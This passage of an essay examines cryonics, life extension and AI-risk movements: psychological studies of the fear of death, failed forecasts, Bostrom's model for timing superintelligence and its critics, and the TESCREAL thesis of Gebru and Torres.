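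The cryonicists on LessWrong were therefore probably too optimistic, but at 17.5 per cent they did not believe that rescue was likely. Other readers usually gave lower estimates. The most common answer in 2014 was 10 per cent, and respondents over 26 had a median of 7 per cent, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*. Ralph Merkle's estimate of 85 per cent, even with all its conditions, is far from typical.

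### Experiments on the fear of death

Psychologists have studied the motive. Terror management theory holds that people control their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that let them feel they will somehow outlast it. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. The researchers distract both groups for a few minutes, then compare their opinions.

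In *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (2018), Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues found that reminders of death increased support for indefinite life extension among people who were not very religious. The reminders also weakened these people's belief in an afterlife, which seemed to explain the increase. An essay that presented life extension as plausible had the same two effects. The result fits a movement made up largely of secular people.

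But the experiment measured support rather than belief, and the charge of self-deception is about belief. Someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about dying may sensibly want more research on ageing without expecting it to succeed any sooner. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* describes a study in which people with a strong fear of death wanted to live longer than they expected to. Their fear was linked to how long they wanted to live, but evidently did not lead them to believe they would live that long.

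A later experiment tested whether the idea of life extension is comforting. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender*, had 110 American students write about their own death and then read an article on life extension, on evidence for an afterlife, or on teleportation. The students then completed word fragments, six of which could become words connected with death. For example, "coff" followed by two blanks could become "coffee" or "coffin".

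Men who had read about life extension produced an average of 1.58 death words, compared with 2.65 after the article on the afterlife and 2.13 after the one on teleportation. The abstract says that life extension significantly reduced thoughts of death compared with the control condition, which is true only if the afterlife article counts as the control. The difference from teleportation, the neutral topic, was not statistically significant, so the afterlife article may have made the men think more about death, rather than the life-extension article making them think about it less. The experiment included only 34 men, about eleven for each article. Among the women, no difference was significant.

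There is much better evidence that men and women differ in their attitudes to life extension. *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* reports four studies of a total of 5,000 students. In all four, men supported life extension more than women did, while women believed more in an afterlife. Maes had noticed that the colleagues who hoped to upload themselves were all men. She guessed that pregnancy and birth give women a more physical experience of making a copy of themselves, but the student surveys did not test this.

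There are also doubts about the whole method. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five studies that used the standard writing task and did not find the usual effects. Combined, the effects did not differ significantly from zero. Most of these studies measured how harshly Americans judged the author of an essay criticising their country, so they are not direct evidence about life extension. The paper does not reject the theory, but its results are a good reason to repeat the experiments on life extension before relying on them.

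### What happened to the forecasts

Some of the movements' forecasts have now come due, along with one by a critic.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Leary: science can assure people of longer life, "leading to immortality" | late 1970s | early 1980s | Wrong |
| A contributor to the extropian FAQ: robots that repair cells | 1990s | mid-2020s at the latest | Nobody has built one |
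| Ray Kurzweil: technology that could return him to a biological age of forty | 2009 | 2024 | Wrong |
| A forecast cited by Armstrong and Sotala: AI replaces scientists and other thinking professions | 2011 | 2021 | Wrong by that date |
| Carrico: no new therapy adds five years to life expectancy | 2013 | 2023 | Right |
| Vernor Vinge: intelligence greater than human | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |

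Forecasts about ageing have done badly. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, a 2022 review, states that no proven intervention extends the human lifespan. Kurzweil's later prediction of longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s can still come true, but it would need a sudden change. Forecasts about molecular nanotechnology have done no better.

Cryonics is harder to judge because its supporters have rarely said when revival will happen. Merkle proposed waiting 150 years before counting the survivors. Nobody has revived a patient, but few cryonicists expected a revival by now, so they have had no missed date to explain away. The obstacles are large. According to the 2022 review, each kind of tissue needs its own cooling procedure, while a whole-body patient receives only one. Patients also die of different causes, so doctors would have to design a separate revival for each.

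AI is the main exception. The early forecasts, including Good's, failed, but the later ones now look much better than most sceptics expected, because AI agents already carry out long tasks on their own. Vinge's deadline is still four years away.

Forecasters who extrapolated from computing power, such as Kurzweil and the contributors to the extropian FAQ, were more accurate than might be expected from their crude methods. The Singularity Institute had thought that progress in AI depended mainly on new ideas about software, but it also required enormous amounts of computing.

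The worst failures concern the technologies that would save people from death most directly, as we would expect if the enthusiasts were deceiving themselves. But a simpler explanation is that people are often too optimistic about technology, even when their lives do not depend on it. One reader discussing *AI timeline predictions* said that nuclear fusion is always 30 to 50 years away. The L5 Society's space settlements never appeared either. Software is also easier to improve quickly than the human body, because researchers may need decades to find out whether a treatment lengthens life.

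### Would a wishful thinker predict extinction?

Members of the movements replied to the charge. In blog posts in December 2007, Yudkowsky argued that every cause, however good, tends to become a cult unless its members work to prevent it. People who admire an idea begin to see its benefits everywhere, and criticism starts to feel like disloyalty. After a disappointment, the moderate members leave first, so those who remain are more extreme on average even if nobody has changed their mind.

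Knowing about a danger does not make people immune to it, and Karnofsky complained that the institute had not tested whether its supporters reasoned any better. Yudkowsky's account can be checked. If doubters had been leaving LessWrong, its veterans should have been more confident about cryonics than its newcomers, but in 2012 and 2013 they were less confident on average.

A stronger reply is that wishful thinking does not lead people to expect extinction. By 2003 Yudkowsky had moved from hoping for a superintelligence to fearing one, which somebody looking for comfort would not have done.

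This refutes the simple charge that the institute's staff believed in a Singularity because it promised to save them, but it doesn't refute the same charge against the many enthusiasts who expected the Singularity to go well. Karnofsky noted that neither Kurzweil nor Peter Thiel, the institute's two most prominent supporters, seemed to share its view of the danger. Kurzweil's forecasts also most closely resemble a plan for the forecaster's own survival.

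A frightening belief can still involve wishful thinking. The institute taught that disaster was likely by default, but that a small group with the right theory might prevent it, and that a Friendly AI could then solve most other problems, including death. Someone who accepted this could hope both to be rescued and to be one of the rescuers. Karnofsky's accusation of wishful thinking was about the staff's faith in their own reasoning, so their pessimism about AI does not refute it.

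People may also accept the end of the world more easily if they expect to survive it. In experiments described by PsyPost, a psychology news site, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul agreed more with an article predicting the end of the world. The effect remained when the researchers moved the disaster 50 to 200 years into the future, so that it would not kill the participants' families. This may help explain religious prophecies of doom, but it does not explain well why some atheists expect AI to destroy everything they care about.

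The reply is also weaker against the second half of the charge, that like-minded friends protect a belief. A group can pass on and defend a terrifying idea as well as a comforting one. In one LessWrong survey, people with closer ties to the community expected the Singularity sooner and also thought a global catastrophe more likely. They may have learned this from one another, or people who already believed it may have been more eager to join. Fear of death doesn't explain either possibility very well, because the people closest to the group also saw more danger ahead.

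## Do these movements still belong together?

The movements are now mostly separate as organisations. Since 2013, research on AI safety and research on ageing have each gained money and staff from outside the old network, while cryonics has stayed small. Some rich donors still support more than one of these causes. Some of the people most afraid of AI still hope for the future that transhumanists imagined, but they disagree about how soon anyone should build a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, a former adviser to Yudkowsky's institute, are two of the best-known people on opposite sides of this disagreement.

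### New money and new people

In the years after it changed its name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked mainly on mathematics. Its researchers asked, for example, how a machine should reason about a world that contains the machine itself. In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its new work, and in 2020 it reported that its main new projects had made too little progress. By January 2024 its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they put policy and public communication first.

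MIRI set out in 2000 to build a self-improving AI, but by 2025 it was campaigning to stop anyone from building one. In September of that year Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes their proposal as a global ban, with no end date, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

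MIRI kept some of the views it once shared with the transhumanists. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest using a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity prepare for it.

Concern about AI also spread far beyond MIRI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, then the most cited computer scientist, signed it. Fisher and Severini recount that within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was telling governments to take the warning seriously.

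Academic research on safety grew as well. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify the papers accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share about safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Because the conferences also nearly tripled in size, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to almost 1,300 a year. Most of the people who wrote them cannot have been among the few dozen who once linked L5, Alcor and the Extropians. Nobody seems to have asked these authors about cryonics, but even among the LessWrong readers who answered surveys, no more than 5 per cent had signed up for it.

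Research on ageing now has its own investors, and a biologist can work for the companies they fund without having any opinion about the Singularity. Google set up Calico in 2013 to study ageing, and soon hired Cynthia Kenyon, who had attended the L5 Society in its early days. Altos Labs, which tries to rejuvenate cells, opened in 2022 with $3 billion, more than 800 times what Peter Thiel had pledged to the Methuselah Foundation in 2006.

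The causes have stayed closer together among the very rich. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy life. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave large sums to both MIRI and the SENS Foundation in the winter of 2017–18, although the staff of the two organisations may have had little to do with each other by then.

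### Bostrom's case against a long wait

People who expect AI to cure ageing can object that a ban on superintelligence would also lead to deaths. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, and replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

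The paper considers only the interests of people who are alive now. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left. Suppose also that a superintelligence that turned out well would keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, so that people lived another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching gives a longer average life than never launching when

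(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also launch later, once safety research had reduced the risk that launching would kill everyone. In Bostrom's model, this risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5 per cent of people die annually from ordinary causes. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by about five percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but they had a 50 per cent chance of dying in the launch anyway, so the net loss is only about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19 per cent, and waiting another year would lose as many lives as it saved, so the best choice in the model is to launch.

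The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best time to wait.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

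The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people do not need to wait long.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before it, the wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people are also reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, it rises to 8.4.

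Bostrom also thinks researchers will learn most once they have a finished system to test. In one scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is five years away, and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year until AGI arrives. Developers should then pause for 1.3 years before using the machine widely. If they could also speed up the earlier work, they should launch about 11 months before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

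The model's death rate is much too high for the near future. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left each have a one in 40 chance of dying every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. At that rate, in the simple model, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes about 20 years instead of nine. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since the people alive today would be older by then and dying faster.

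Bostrom acknowledges that progress against ageing without superintelligence would also weaken the case for hurrying to build it. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence. Someone who wants to delay AI therefore has a good reason to support ordinary research on ageing. Cryonics could in principle help too, by giving people who die during the delay some chance of revival, but only about 4,000 people have signed up, so it would hardly change the calculation.

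### What the calculation leaves out

Most of Bostrom's critics object to what his calculation includes. It leaves out future generations entirely, although he had done more than almost anyone to persuade philosophers to take them seriously. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) contrasts the new paper with the caution of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

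Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, looked at a similar trade-off for humanity as a whole and was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might therefore fail to make the world safer, because such people could respond by launching AGI sooner.

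In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom had also misdescribed the people alive now. Kulveit said that they want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he had discussed family ties. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. This reply does not address the point about the world ending, which Bostrom said belonged in a separate analysis.

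Another commenter applied Bostrom's reasoning to the past. If every earlier generation had been willing to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender of the paper replied that most people care little about the distant future, citing a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But people can care less about their descendants than about their parents and still think extinction would be terrible. The calculation assumes they would be indifferent to extinction, and the survey doesn't show that.

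The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier. In *Full speed ahead!*, he guesses that if someone offered ordinary people a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, most would think the question mad. He thinks the developers of superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more obvious, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission.

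Bostrom says that the paper supports no particular policy and that he would not necessarily endorse its point of view, all things considered. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret military programmes or becoming permanent. Kulveit expected readers to forget the qualifications and remember only that speed is good. That month, in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) headed a summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although the next line did mention pausing. In the copy of the paper on Bostrom's website, he says it is "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the copy on the forum he calls this "plausible".

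Bostrom and Yudkowsky both think superintelligence could kill everyone or make life far better. They were on the same side when the main task was to persuade people that superintelligence was possible. Now that companies are trying to build it, whether someone wants to hurry or wait depends on how large they think the risk is and how much they value people not yet born.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, think the movements are fundamentally united despite these disagreements. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argue that a single bundle of ideologies drives the race to build AGI and that it has its roots in eugenics. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* reports that they coined the name TESCREAL for this bundle while Torres was editing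 a series on eugenics.

The first three letters of TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism. C stands for modern cosmism, whose followers look forward to minds spreading through the universe. R stands for the rationalism of the LessWrong community, EA for effective altruism, and L for longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the very distant future. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" and the next three movements variations of it.

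Cryonics and life extension have no letters of their own in TESCREAL, but the label includes them as things that transhumanists want. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's critique of the label, starts its definition of transhumanism with indefinitely long lives. TESCREAL therefore describes a newer and wider grouping than the one that formed in California before 1990.

Gebru and Torres used the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about projects and money, and historical work on eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, lists four properties that they think the seven ideologies share: common origins and communities, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence.

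**Origins in eugenics.** Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, from the late nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to control who had children. In the second, in the 1990s, proponents hoped to use genetic engineering to improve people within a single generation. The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented for Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

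The later links are weaker. According to a digest of the paper by Globaia, the transhumanist movement came about thirty years after the word "transhumanism". During that time, the people who did most to bring the movement together were mainly interested in freezing the dead, settling space and building molecular machines. Eugenics was one of several ancestors of transhumanism.

Common ancestry would not show common aims. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but a pollster can use correlation without supporting eugenics. What transhumanists propose now is better evidence of their aims. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want genetically engineered geniuses. Critics can reasonably call this a form of eugenics, but an interest in genetic enhancement does not show support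 for forced sterilisation or for ranking races.

The claim that these communities overlap has more evidence behind it than any other part of the thesis. Mailing lists, boards and conference programmes show that leading transhumanists, extropians and Singularitarians knew one another, and LessWrong grew out of the same circle. Bostrom, for example, has ties to transhumanism, the Singularity Institute and longtermism. But documents about leaders do not show what ordinary members believe. By 2022 few LessWrong readers seem to have thought of transhumanism as a neighbouring community.

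The texts also support the claim that these movements combine utopia and apocalypse. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres point out that the same people expect a well-designed AGI to solve nearly every problem and a badly designed one to cause "doom". Bostrom's timing paper, for example, weighs a life of 1,400 years against the death of everyone on Earth. This combination is much less typical of effective altruists who work on malaria.

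**Discriminatory attitudes.** Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by prominent figures, and object to the support some of those figures have given to Charles Murray, whose writing on race and intelligence they regard as scientific racism. In at least one undisputed case, Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for a 1990s email to the Extropians' list that contained a racial slur and a claim that black people are less intelligent. Gebru and Torres also treat the community's great interest in IQ as an inheritance from eugenics. Examples like these establish that such attitudes exist among leading members, but showing that they are "pervasive", as Gebru and Torres maintain, would require comparing a representative sample of members with similar people outside the movement.

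The paper names several current or former billionaires who support these ideologies or their vision of the future, including Musk, Altman, Tallinn and the investor Marc Andreessen, and says they have given the bundle tens of billions of dollars. Their wealth and many of their gifts are on record. But adding the gifts together assumes that they served the same purpose. Tallinn has funded research on the dangers of AI for years, while Fisher and Severini report that Andreessen dismisses people who warn about those dangers as "naive ideologues" or opportunists.

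### Did these ideas start the race to build AGI?

In *TESCREAL*, a reference entry written after the 2024 paper, Torres states that the race to build AGI "emerged out of" the movement. This has strong support as an account of how the companies began. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Two DeepMind founders spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and Thiel became one of the company's first investors. Tallinn, once a major donor to the Singularity Institute, led the first large investment in Anthropic.

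Fisher and Severini reach a similar conclusion without relying on eugenics. They begin their history of expectations about AGI with the Singularitarians. That movement went out of fashion, but they believe it profoundly influenced how technical experts think about AI. Some of those experts avoided the movement's language because it sounded mystical, but kept many of its assumptions about technological progress.

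It is harder to show that the ideologies keep the race going. In the first Truthdig article, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits and says that the ideology is the other essential part of the explanation. But once a product earns billions, a company has a reason to improve it, whatever ideas influenced its founders. To separate the two motives, a historian would need to find decisions in which a company gave up money for the ideology, or compare these companies with others whose founders had no contact with the movement.

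Torres's entry also describes the movement as believing that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control. That does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who are asking for a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky founded the Singularitarian mailing list and LessWrong, so a description of singularitarianism and rationalism that contradicts his main political demand needs correcting.

Other academics have started to use the thesis as a premise. The theologian Oliver Dürr connects the acronym with eugenics in *Transhumanism*, a popular article. Silva and Oduro go further and argue that AI safety leaves out racism because of the field's intellectual roots. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

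Those counts are good evidence of neglect but weak evidence about its cause. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race in their whole collection, and 55 per cent of them came from the three ethics conferences, so only about 0.2 per cent of papers at the other seven focused on race. Eight out of 2,182 is about 0.4 per cent, but that includes papers that only mentioned race. Machine learning researchers seldom write about race whether or not they work on safety, and most of them have no particular connection with transhumanism.

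### The replies, and what Torres answers

In 2023 James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist who helped run the World Transhumanist Association, wrote a reply with the researcher Eli Sennesh. They accuse the critics of thinking like conspiracy theorists by treating a complicated set of philosophies as one reactionary plot led by rich men in Silicon Valley. They want a left-wing futurism that corrects these philosophies' faults and uses the technology. The Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times* (2025) shows that they were still making this case.

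It is unfair to call the 2024 paper a conspiracy theory, because it relies largely on published writings and known donations, and its argument does not depend on a secret plan. The complaint about politics is better founded. Transhumanists range from libertarians to socialists, and Hughes spent years opposing the extropians' politics. Because the label covers both Hughes and Andreessen, it is a poor guide to a person's views on who should own the technology or pay for it.

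Torres answers that such opponents want the same future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the thesis from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, cites an article in which Torres compares effective altruists with "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and finds their visions of the future "more or less identical". This is partly true even of the people who want a ban, since Yudkowsky and Soares apparently hope for a superintelligence eventually. But people who want the same distant future can still disagree about whether a government should shut down every large AI laboratory this year, which is the question voters and ministers have to decide.

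Many of the people described also reject the label. Gebru and Torres answer that the ideologies can drive the race to build AGI even though many who work on it do not hold them or realize how close their own views are. That is reasonable, because an engineer can help carry out a plan without sharing its author's philosophy. But it means that a denial can never count against the thesis, so the evidence has to come from what companies and donors do.

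Some defenders have used the same method against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' complaints about millenarianism to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if the post is right about where those complaints came from, their origin doesn't refute them, just as Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society doesn't refute life extension.
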